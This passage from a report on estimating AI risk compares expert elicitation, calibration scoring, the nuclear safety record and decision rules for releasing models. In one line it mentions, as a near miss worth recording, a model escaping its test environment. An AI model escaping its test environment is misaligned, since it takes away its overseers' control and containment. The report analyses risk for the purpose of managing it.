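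SaferAI's results show a similar pattern. In the human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario, the mean increase in risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

### Averaging experts who disagree

Analysts who want a single probability from a group of experts can average the answers in more than one way. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the arithmetic average is 5.5 per cent. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is about 3.2 per cent. A regulator with a limit of 4 per cent would refuse the AI model using the arithmetic average and accept it using the geometric average. If the experts disagree more, with answers of 0.01 and 10 per cent, the two averages are about 5 and 0.3 per cent, a sixteenfold difference.

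Picking each expert equally often, as SaferAI does, is a form of arithmetic averaging. This makes sense if any one of the experts might be right and nobody knows which, but one very alarmed expert can account for nearly all of the estimated risk. The geometric average makes more sense if all the experts are trying to estimate the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But very low estimates pull it down a lot, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

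The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean hardly matters when the probabilities are fairly large and close together. The five final answers on the fourth puzzle have an arithmetic mean of 48 per cent and a geometric mean of 46 per cent. The choice matters most for catastrophic risks, because the probabilities are small and experts often differ by factors of ten or more. A developer that chose the method after seeing the answers could pick whichever mean was under the limit, so the method should be fixed beforehand.

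Any average also hides how the answers are distributed. In the workshop, nobody answered between 33 and 55 per cent on the fourth puzzle, so the average of 48 per cent represents no one's opinion. A reader would learn more from the two groups of answers and the reasons behind each.

### Results for the nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues compared three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was for amateurs who send deceptive messages. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI can write personalised emails and collect information about targets. Expected harm rose considerably further with the hypothetical model.

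The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by the most capable states, where expected harm was lower with the AI of 2025 than without it. The language model's rationale was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues point to another cause, which is that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

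Under the PERT formula, narrower limits can make risk appear to fall even when the most likely value stays the same. If the baseline has a most likely value of 20 and limits of 10 and 100, its mean is about 32. If the estimate with AI has the same most likely value but limits of 15 and 25, its mean is 20, which is 37 per cent lower. It would be rash to conclude from this that AI makes espionage less harmful.

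The factor in the risk equation that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario. It was sometimes the number of attackers, sometimes the probability that an attack succeeded and sometimes the damage per successful attack, but never the number of attempts per attacker. The reasons generated by the language model for this included practical limits, such as the greater risk that police would detect the attackers. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better evidence on one of them would still leave much of it.

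The results are mixed on whether AI helps attackers take on bigger targets. In the ransomware scenarios, the number of groups attacking small firms rose with AI capability, while the number attacking large firms barely changed. In the critical infrastructure scenarios, more attackers turned to large sites, but successful attacks on large sites grew less than those on small sites.

In almost every scenario, the range of possible outcomes widened as AI capability increased, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, where a developer would most need them.

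Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They call the results illustrative but think that comparisons, such as which attack stage AI helps most, may be useful for setting priorities. This caution seems right, since human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. The "seven of nine" figure mostly summarises the estimates of one language model, which tended to be lower than people's. The scenarios also assume that defences stay the same, which pushes the estimates up.

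### Narrow questions and the bottom line

Analysts could give specialists everything known about a new AI model and ask directly how much damage they expect it to cause in a year, instead of asking about the stages of an attack. The specialists can then allow for reactions that SaferAI's equation leaves out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable attack or governments stepping in when the damage gets bad enough. They can also use evidence that two benchmarks don't capture, such as reports from companies that have tried the model.

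Breaking a risk into steps helps most when people know more about the steps than about the whole, as nuclear engineers do. For cybercrime, the success rate of each step is largely a guess, so multiplying the rates adds less information.

Narrow questions can also hide disagreement. Suppose nine specialists roughly agree on the chance of success at each stage, but their own estimates of yearly damage differ tenfold. They must then disagree about how the stages combine or about something the equation leaves out. Analysts who ask only about the stages and multiply the answers themselves will report much more agreement than there is.

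A question about total damage leaves each expert to fill in many more details than a question about a single step. Even in the first workshop, where the question concerned only one step, participants made different assumptions about the victim's defences and the time available. Two experts estimating yearly damage may imagine different attackers, victims and responses, so their answers could differ even if they agreed on all the facts, or match by coincidence.

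Narrow estimates are also more useful after the elicitation. They show which stage AI helps most, which a company needs to know when it chooses safeguards. An outsider who thinks one figure is wrong can change it and see what happens to the total. A figure of $500 million based on a specialist's overall impression gives the outsider much less to check, even if the specialist explains it well.

It is probably best to ask experts both kinds of question. If the equation gave $50 million and the same experts' direct estimates averaged $500 million, either the equation left out something they considered important or their overall impressions didn't fit their detailed judgements. Analysts should not automatically prefer either figure. SaferAI's two studies do not include this comparison, so they cannot show how much accuracy their detailed method gains or loses.

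### Asking 272 experts directly

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts from universities, governments, companies and AI safety institutes. For each of 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, the experts directly estimated how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, in the five years to 2030. The survey therefore combined ordered categories with probabilities.

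The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were. With "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, it remained above 5 per cent for all 24 and above 10 per cent for five: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. MIT notes that most established approaches to managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

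The definition of a catastrophe behind these figures is very broad. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in modern history, but Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If AI added $20 billion of losses from cyberattacks each year, the total would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. Some experts may have counted such gradual losses and others only sudden events.

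The 24 risks also overlap. If 18 of them were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Few of the experts would probably accept that figure. Competition between developers, for example, is listed as a separate risk, but it would do much of its damage by making other listed risks worse. The probabilities can't be combined without knowing how far the experts were describing the same events.

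The averages may also hide wide disagreement. If nine experts in ten put a risk at 1 per cent and the tenth put it at 91 per cent, the average would be 10 per cent, the same as if all ten had said 10 per cent. A regulator might respond very differently to these two panels. It would want to know what the tenth expert on the first panel had seen, but it could reasonably start acting on the second panel's figure.

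The survey covers AI as a whole, so no developer could use it to decide whether to release a particular model. SaferAI's method connects its estimates to a model's test scores, but each scenario takes specialists weeks. The survey's 272 answers are no easier to verify than those of nine experts, since people who share sources and assumptions can all be wrong in the same direction.

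## Testing whether the estimates are calibrated

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong, so a regulator needs some way to check their probabilities against events. Weather forecasters can do this every day, but AI catastrophes have not happened, so researchers have had to look for indirect tests. Each test checks only part of a risk estimate.

### Calibration, sharpness and scores

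A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events to which she gives 10 per cent happen about one time in ten. Calibration alone doesn't take much insight, because someone who knows that it rains on 30 per cent of days can say "30 per cent" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. A good forecaster is also sharp, meaning that her forecasts move far from the average, towards 0 or 100 per cent.

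Two common scores reward both qualities, and lower is better on each. The Brier score, used above to test EPSS, is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

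Suppose that every week for 100 weeks, three forecasters estimate the chance that a ransomware attack will close a hospital in their country. Attacks close hospitals in 20 of those weeks.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Weeks with a closure | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% every week | 20 of 100 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 80% in 20 weeks, 5% in the other 80 | 16 of the 20, 4 of the 80 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
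| Cleo | 99% and 0.1% in the same weeks as Ben | 16 of the 20, 4 of the 80 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Ana is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help a hospital decide when to put extra staff on duty. Ben is calibrated and much sharper. Cleo picks the same weeks as Ben but is far too confident. Her Brier score is almost as good as his, but her logarithmic score is nearly as bad as Ana's because four closures came in weeks when she had put the chance at one in 1,000. If she had put it at zero in one of those weeks, her logarithmic score would have been infinite.

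The Brier score is a poor guide to forecasts of rare events. If a disaster happens one time in 1,000, a forecaster who always says zero and one who always gives the correct probability both score 0.001, to three decimal places.

### Years without a catastrophe

If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, independently of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of p if it would give the observed record less than a 5 per cent chance. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 26 per cent, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

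| Yearly risk to rule out | Event-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

For small risks, the number of years is roughly three divided by the probability.

Scoring rules do not avoid this problem. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, ten years without a catastrophe are only 1.1 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first. A single catastrophe would favour the first forecaster by 100 to one, but by then the estimates would have failed to help prevent it.

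The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. Developers release more capable models every few months, so a record of few or no incidents with old models is weak evidence about the risk of the next one.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers have much more experience, because hundreds of reactors run at once. Their field offers the longest test of whether people can estimate the probability of a rare disaster by modelling the steps that lead to it.

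The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large study of this kind, in October 1975. Its analysts traced the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated how likely each was. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the NRC asked a group led by Harold Lewis of the University of California to review the study. The group praised the general method and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study's margins of error were much too small. This was partly because the data were thin and because common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once, were hard to quantify.

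On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. It kept the method, and its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. SaferAI's analysts ask readers to treat their cyber estimates in much the same way.

The Reactor Safety Study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures on which regulators had concentrated. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 resulted from such faults. One accident could not show whether the study's overall probability estimate was right, but it was good evidence that the analysts had focused on the right kinds of failure.

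Later researchers compared the estimated accident rates with the historical record. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in about 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. Manufacturers of three newer designs had estimated between one and seven accidents per ten million reactor-years. At the highest of those rates, the world's reactors would have been expected to have about 0.01 accidents by then. Raju calculated a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was as low as one in ten million.

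None of the eight accidents involved these newer reactor designs, so the comparison does not test the manufacturers' figures directly. The new reactors would have to be at least 700 times safer than the past average for the figures to be right. Raju allowed for exponential improvement in safety over time and for large differences between regions, and still could not reconcile the estimates with the record.

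In a later FAQ about its methods, the NRC objects to such statistics. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, although designs and sites differ and operators have made major improvements after accidents. The results also range from about one in 10,000 to one in 500 per reactor-year, depending on which reactors people count. The NRC adds that its models do not make predictions, just as a model of two fair dice does not predict the next roll. That is a good defence against a single surprising accident, but if accidents kept happening more often than a model implied, they would eventually be evidence against it, just as repeated twelves would be evidence that the dice were not fair.

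The individual estimates within the models have been more accurate than the totals. The NRC found that the failure rates analysts had assumed for components generally agreed with operating experience. The estimates for whole safety systems were reasonably consistent with experience in four of the five types examined, and there were too few data to judge the fifth. Early analysts also used expert judgement to estimate how often the initial faults occur, and these estimates turned out to be too high. Experts therefore do not always underestimate, even in a field where some of the totals look much too low.

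Much of the trouble with total risk estimates comes from multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent. Raju recalls that in 1966 General Electric estimated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe by assuming that three major systems would each fail once in 100 years, independently. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the Fukushima complex's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

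An AI developer that treated its safeguards as independent would have far fewer records for discovering the mistake. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider the nuclear models weak on the absolute level of overall risk. They want to complement the models with statistics, including statistics on precursors, which are lesser events that could have led to something worse. AI developers could collect similar records of near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing damage.

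### When the model itself is wrong

An estimate also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a risk model gives a probability of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The overall probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility that the model is wrong. A regulator with a limit of ten in a million would have to refuse the system, even though its estimated risk was ten times below the limit.

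The correction matters most for claims that something is almost certainly safe. It hardly changes large probabilities. With the same doubts about the model, an estimate of 5 per cent would stay at about 5 per cent.

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular argument is wrong, so Ord and colleagues estimate rough bounds from how often people make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results. Experts in the hard sciences make mistakes too. The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers'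 model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation, and apply this to the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that a collider in New York State would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion a year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but the experts had missed the flaw. The same problem arises when years without human extinction are used as evidence about its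 risk.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. A physicist had put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below one in 10⁴⁰, but the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than that.

Ord and colleagues argue that if an estimate close to zero is wrong, the true risk is probably higher, because there is almost no room below the estimate. In their main example, doubt about the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate raises it to about one in a million. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their own reasoning was mistaken, the estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

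A second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two risk models each had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors were unrelated, the chance that both were wrong would be one in 10,000, and the eleven in a million in the first example would fall to about 1.1 in a million. Independence is hard to achieve for AI because two groups of analysts may use the same benchmarks, consult the same specialists and miss the same routes to harm.

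### Seed questions

Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts instead of the risk model. According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, analysts mix the questions they care about with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn. They score each expert on the seed questions and give more weight to the experts who did well. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer nobody knows at the time but everyone can check later.

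Experts usually give three values for each quantity, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains the two scores. Statistical accuracy is a p-value that measures how plausible the expert's record would be if the stated percentiles were right. Informativeness measures how narrowly the expert concentrates probability. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight.

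On 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should see about one answer fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. If two answers fell outside the range at each end, the accuracy score would be about 0.6, which is respectable. With four outside at each end, it would be about 0.006. An expert with the lower score would need ranges about a hundred times as informative to get the same weight. Informativeness scores rarely differ by much more than a factor of two, so an overconfident expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

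The method has a long record. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments…”*, which concerns estimates of sea-level rise, cites a database of 45 professional studies. It also describes a check on 62 studies, in which researchers calculated the weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The commentary presents the results as evidence for using performance weights instead of equal weights, though its writers use the method themselves.

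SaferAI gave its experts practice exercises but weighted the experts equally. It could test them by asking, for instance, how many flaws the American cybersecurity agency will add to its catalogue of exploited flaws next quarter, or what score the next leading AI model will get on Cybench. Such questions would identify experts whose ranges are too narrow. They would be less useful for resolving the dispute in SaferAI's first workshop over how much a puzzle-solving model helps real criminals. A good seed question on that subject needs a known answer about AI's effect on actual attacks, and hardly any such answers exist. Also, an expert who predicts software flaws well may have no special insight into pandemics.

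### Backtesting on smaller harms

Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk model on the smaller, more common disasters that it also predicts. Cybercrime is a natural place to start, since it causes losses every week. If a model predicted ten attacks a year costing over $10 million each, and 45 happened in two years, its estimate was probably too low.

A good record on small losses may reveal little about large ones. Consider two invented models that make the same predictions for common attacks:

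| Attacks costing more than | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| $100 million | 1 a year | 1 a year |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 years |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |

Five years without an attack costing more than $1 billion would be unsurprising under either model, with a probability of about 61 per cent under the first and 95 per cent under the second. Yet their probabilities for a $100 billion attack differ by a factor of a thousand. Backtesting can expose a model that gets common losses wrong, but when two models give similar estimates for those losses, the choice between them depends on theory.

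The data are also poor. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. People who worked on the SaferAI and Berkeley methods and on Wisakanto's wide bands wrote the paper, and they accept that AI risk models lack the retrospective validation that flood models have. Sources differ widely on how much damage cyberattacks do, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals use AI in less obvious ways, analysts will also find it harder to identify attacks made without it, so the baseline will become uncertain.

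Jackson and colleagues propose testing the parts of a model separately. Before adding the result of an uplift study on novice hackers to the model, analysts could compare it with their experts' estimate. This would check one step of an attack, much as the NRC checked pumps and valves, but it would not show whether the list of steps was complete.

They also suggest checks that don't require data on outcomes, such as varying each input to see how much the result changes. Errors in an input matter little if changing it barely affects the result. But like SaferAI's consistency checks, these cannot show that an estimate is accurate.

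### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two are much easier to score. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of human extinction as a basis for policy but accept forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

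The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments on AI and other risks, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. SaferAI's experts estimate the effect of a model at a given level of ability, so misjudging when models will reach that level does not make their estimates wrong. However, a developer may need the estimates for its most capable hypothetical model sooner than planned.

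An expert can underestimate AI progress and still overestimate harm. They might be surprised by how soon a model can break into a well-defended network, yet overestimate how many criminals will use it for that or how slowly defenders will respond. Errors on different questions are also related. Someone who expects slow progress will probably guess too low on 20 benchmark questions at once, which is closer to one mistake than to 20. A good or bad forecasting record therefore means little until it covers many different subjects.

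For questions whose answers won't be known for decades, some researchers use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this method produced forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies that were as good as those from ordinary scoring. They doubt that it works for extinction, because there is little evidence to bring forecasters closer to the truth, and forecasters can see the medians from earlier tournaments and stay near them.

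### The argument against using the probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability without a justification does not meet this standard. If two people said there was an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing in the next ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. A government that bars companies from releasing AI models openly owes them a similar explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability: past cases, a theory or a forecaster's judgement.

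Narayanan and Kapoor reject inductive estimates of the risk of extinction from AI because these require a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers have one for car accidents, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which are no guide to whether anyone will lose control of a highly capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor say the difference between the two cases is a matter of degree. A year's losses from ransomware are much closer to car accidents than to extinction, so their objection is weaker for SaferAI's scenarios than for the disasters that worry people most.

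Astronomers can use physics and records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should happen. The unknowns for AI are technical progress and human decisions, and no comparable theory exists for them. A step-by-step risk model adds some structure, but its inputs are mostly expert judgements, so it has the same weaknesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Forecasting Research Institute's late 2022 tournament to show how unreliable judgement is. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

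| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, and their written reasons contained speculation rather than quantitative models. This is strong evidence against relying on any one figure, but weaker evidence against using the range. Both medians are above one in 1,000, so the disagreement would matter to a government that acts on risks of that size only if it gave a lot of weight to the lowest forecasts.

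Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that a forecaster's track record cannot help, because scoring rules barely penalise overestimates of tiny risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. It would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 per cent sure that the perfect forecaster would score better. They conclude that nobody could detect the bias.

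Most of that difficulty comes from the set-up. If the two forecasters answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. A tournament could ask that many questions about rare events, but we would still have to assume that skill at forecasting bank failures or earthquakes carries over to AI, which brings back the problem of the reference class.

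Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting. The logarithmic score also penalizes a forecast that is too low much more than one that is too high, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the upper end of a range. Both kinds of self-selection are real sources of bias. The scoring rule is less of a problem for estimates of expected harm because, as they note, it encourages forecasters to report the mean of their range, which is the figure needed to calculate expected harm.

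Their last concern is that governments could justify almost any restriction, including a halt to AI development, by multiplying even a 1 per cent chance by billions of deaths. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including negligible ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the demand for better probabilities by arguing that the engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that a government that does nothing about a risk has also made a choice. This shows that officials cannot avoid judging the risk, but not that they should express the judgement as a number.

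A reader's comment under the essay points out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no track record or reference class for that claim either. They place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but does not reduce the risk.

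Their argument is about extinction and public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. It is therefore a stronger objection to a legal limit on the probability of extinction than to a developer using an estimate of cybercrime losses to decide on a release. It also gives no reason to prefer risk tiers. When OpenAI's committee decides that the safeguards on a model rated High are sufficient, it is also judging a risk without a reference class, and outsiders cannot score that judgement because it contains no probability.

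## Decision rules attached to an estimate

An estimate has no consequences without a decision rule, which sets in advance what the developer or regulator will do at each level of risk. Several rules are sensible, and they can lead to different decisions about the same model.

### One estimate, five limits

Suppose analysts describe next year's damage from a model with a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve in which most losses are fairly small and a few are very large. They put the median at $100 million and the 95th percentile at $5 billion. Those two figures determine the rest of the curve, including its mean of about $1.7 billion. The limits in this table are invented.

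| Quantity | Estimate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $100 million | $1 billion | Pass |
| Expected harm (the mean) | $1.7 billion | $1 billion | Fail |
| Chance of losing more than $10 billion | 2.6% | 1% | Fail |
| 95th percentile | $5 billion | $10 billion | Pass |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | $26 billion | $10 billion | Fail |

If a law set a limit of "$1 billion a year" without naming the statistic, the developer could use the median and pass.

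A cap on expected harm requires an estimate of the whole curve, including the part that analysts know least about. In this example, about 30 per cent of the expected harm comes from losses above $100 billion, which the analysts think have a 0.18 per cent chance. It would take more than 1,600 years without such a loss to rule out a chance that high. The cap also looks odd to people who expect a typical year, because the loss has an 88 per cent chance of being below the mean.

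A cap on exceedance probability needs only one point on the curve, but it does not account for the size of losses beyond that point. If every loss above $10 billion became ten times as large, the chance of exceeding $10 billion would still be 2.6 per cent, while the expected harm would rise from $1.7 billion to about $12 billion.

Banks often cap an upper percentile of losses, which they call value-at-risk. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a portfolio with a one-day 95 per cent value-at-risk of $1 million has a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than that in a day. Such a cap is another form of the exceedance rule, since capping the 95th percentile at $10 billion is the same as allowing a 5 per cent chance of losing more than $10 billion. This is why the model passes that limit but fails the 1 per cent one. Like the exceedance rule, value-at-risk doesn't measure how large the losses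 beyond the limit are, so banks also calculate the average loss in those cases, known as conditional value-at-risk. For the model, this is $26 billion, and the worst 5 per cent of cases account for about three quarters of the expected harm.

A percentile can also describe how unsure analysts are about an average, as in SaferAI's simulations. A regulator could require 95 per cent confidence that expected harm is below $1 billion. If the curve in the example showed the analysts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss, they would be only 83 per cent confident, and the model would fail. This rule encourages developers to gather evidence, because narrowing the curve makes the limit easier to meet, but it also rewards analysts for overstating their certainty.

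The choice of rule affects how much safety work a developer must do. The developer would have to cut every loss by about 41 per cent to meet the limit on expected harm, and by about 60 per cent to meet the 1 per cent limit.

### Stricter limits for larger disasters

A regulator can draw a line across the whole exceedance curve instead of choosing one amount of harm, so that the permitted probability falls as the harm grows. Engineers do this for deaths with the FN curves described earlier. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes one point on such a line. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if such accidents are expected more than once in 5,000 years.

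Drawing a line through the point requires choosing a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered chemical plants and other major hazards. It assumed a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. Dutch nuclear regulators use a steeper slope, according to Koessler and colleagues. The regulators allow a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for ten deaths and divide it by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. For 1,000 deaths, the British line would allow one accident in 100,000 years and the Dutch line one in a billion years.

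The table below applies both slopes to the example, starting from a 10 per cent chance of losing more than $1 billion.

| Loss greater than | Estimated chance | Limit, slope −1 | Limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 2.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.18% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| $1 trillion | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

With a slope of −1, the model fails at the first three amounts but passes at $1 trillion. With a slope of −2, it fails at all four, by a factor of more than 500 at $1 trillion. The choice of slope therefore matters most at $1 trillion, where the estimates are weakest.

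People who favour a steep slope think that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each, perhaps because it overwhelms hospitals or destroys a community. Under this view, a regulator with a fixed budget would spend more to prevent each death in a large accident than in a small one, and so would save fewer people. In its guidance for chemical plants, HSE noted that recent research had questioned this aversion to scale, and preferred to guide judgements by the expected number of deaths.

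### As low as reasonably practicable

If a site's risk falls between the levels that British regulators call "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable", its operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator can refuse a safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

For chemical plants, HSE's guidance reduced this to two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? A simple way to answer the second question is to divide the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it would prevent. In 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, so a measure expected to prevent half a death over a plant's life would be worth about £825,000. The operator might have to pay up to about that much if the plant's risk was near the lower limit, and ten times as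 much if it was near the upper limit. HSE acknowledged that it was unclear how the multiple should rise in between.

An AI regulator could do the same calculation in dollars. In the example, a safeguard that halved every loss would avert about $850 million of expected harm, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that amount even without giving safety extra weight. A developer that used the median instead would calculate a benefit of only $50 million and reject most safeguards.

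ALARP gives developers a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met a limit, which a single limit does not. But the rule depends on someone listing the possible safeguards and their costs, and critics call it vague and say that it stifles innovation. HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates, and it finds that this controls the risk effectively in most cases. AI developers have much less established practice to follow, so their decisions would have to depend more on the estimate.

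### Comparing the cost of acting with the harm averted

Suppose acting costs C for certain, and failing to act leads to a loss L with probability p. The expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so it pays to act when:

p > C / L

If a three-month delay to a release would cost $200 million and avert a $10 billion disaster, the developer should delay when the chance of the disaster is above 2 per cent. In the running example the chance is 2.6 per cent, so it should delay. But $10 billion is the smallest loss in that category. The average is about $43 billion, which lowers the threshold to about 0.5 per cent. If the delay would only halve the chance of the disaster, the threshold doubles.

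This rule is useful because it does not require a precise probability. If the threshold is 0.5 per cent, an official can act on an estimate of "between 1 and 10 per cent".

The costs and the harms must be counted for the same people, though. When a delay costs a company $200 million in lost sales, the public may lose almost nothing if a rival sells a similar model, or far more than $200 million if the model would have helped to find new medicines. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators borrowed a benefit-to-risk ratio from aviation, where benefits had been estimated from company revenues, and point out that this method could miss many of AI's benefits, such as advances in basic science.

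The rule also sets no upper limit on the risk it permits. If avoiding the risk would cost $5 billion, the rule would permit a nearly 12 per cent yearly chance of a $43 billion loss. But if L is human extinction, almost any probability justifies almost any cost, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections.

### A budget shared between models

Limiting the risk from each model does not limit the total risk from all models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems. A regulator could divide that total among developers.

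With a budget of $3 billion in expected harm, the model in the example would use up more than half. If five developers had equal shares, each would get $600 million, and this model would fail because it exceeds that share. Giving shares to whoever released first would encourage developers to rush. Auctioning them would put a price on risk and encourage developers to reduce it, but it would also reward any developer that could underestimate its risk without being caught.

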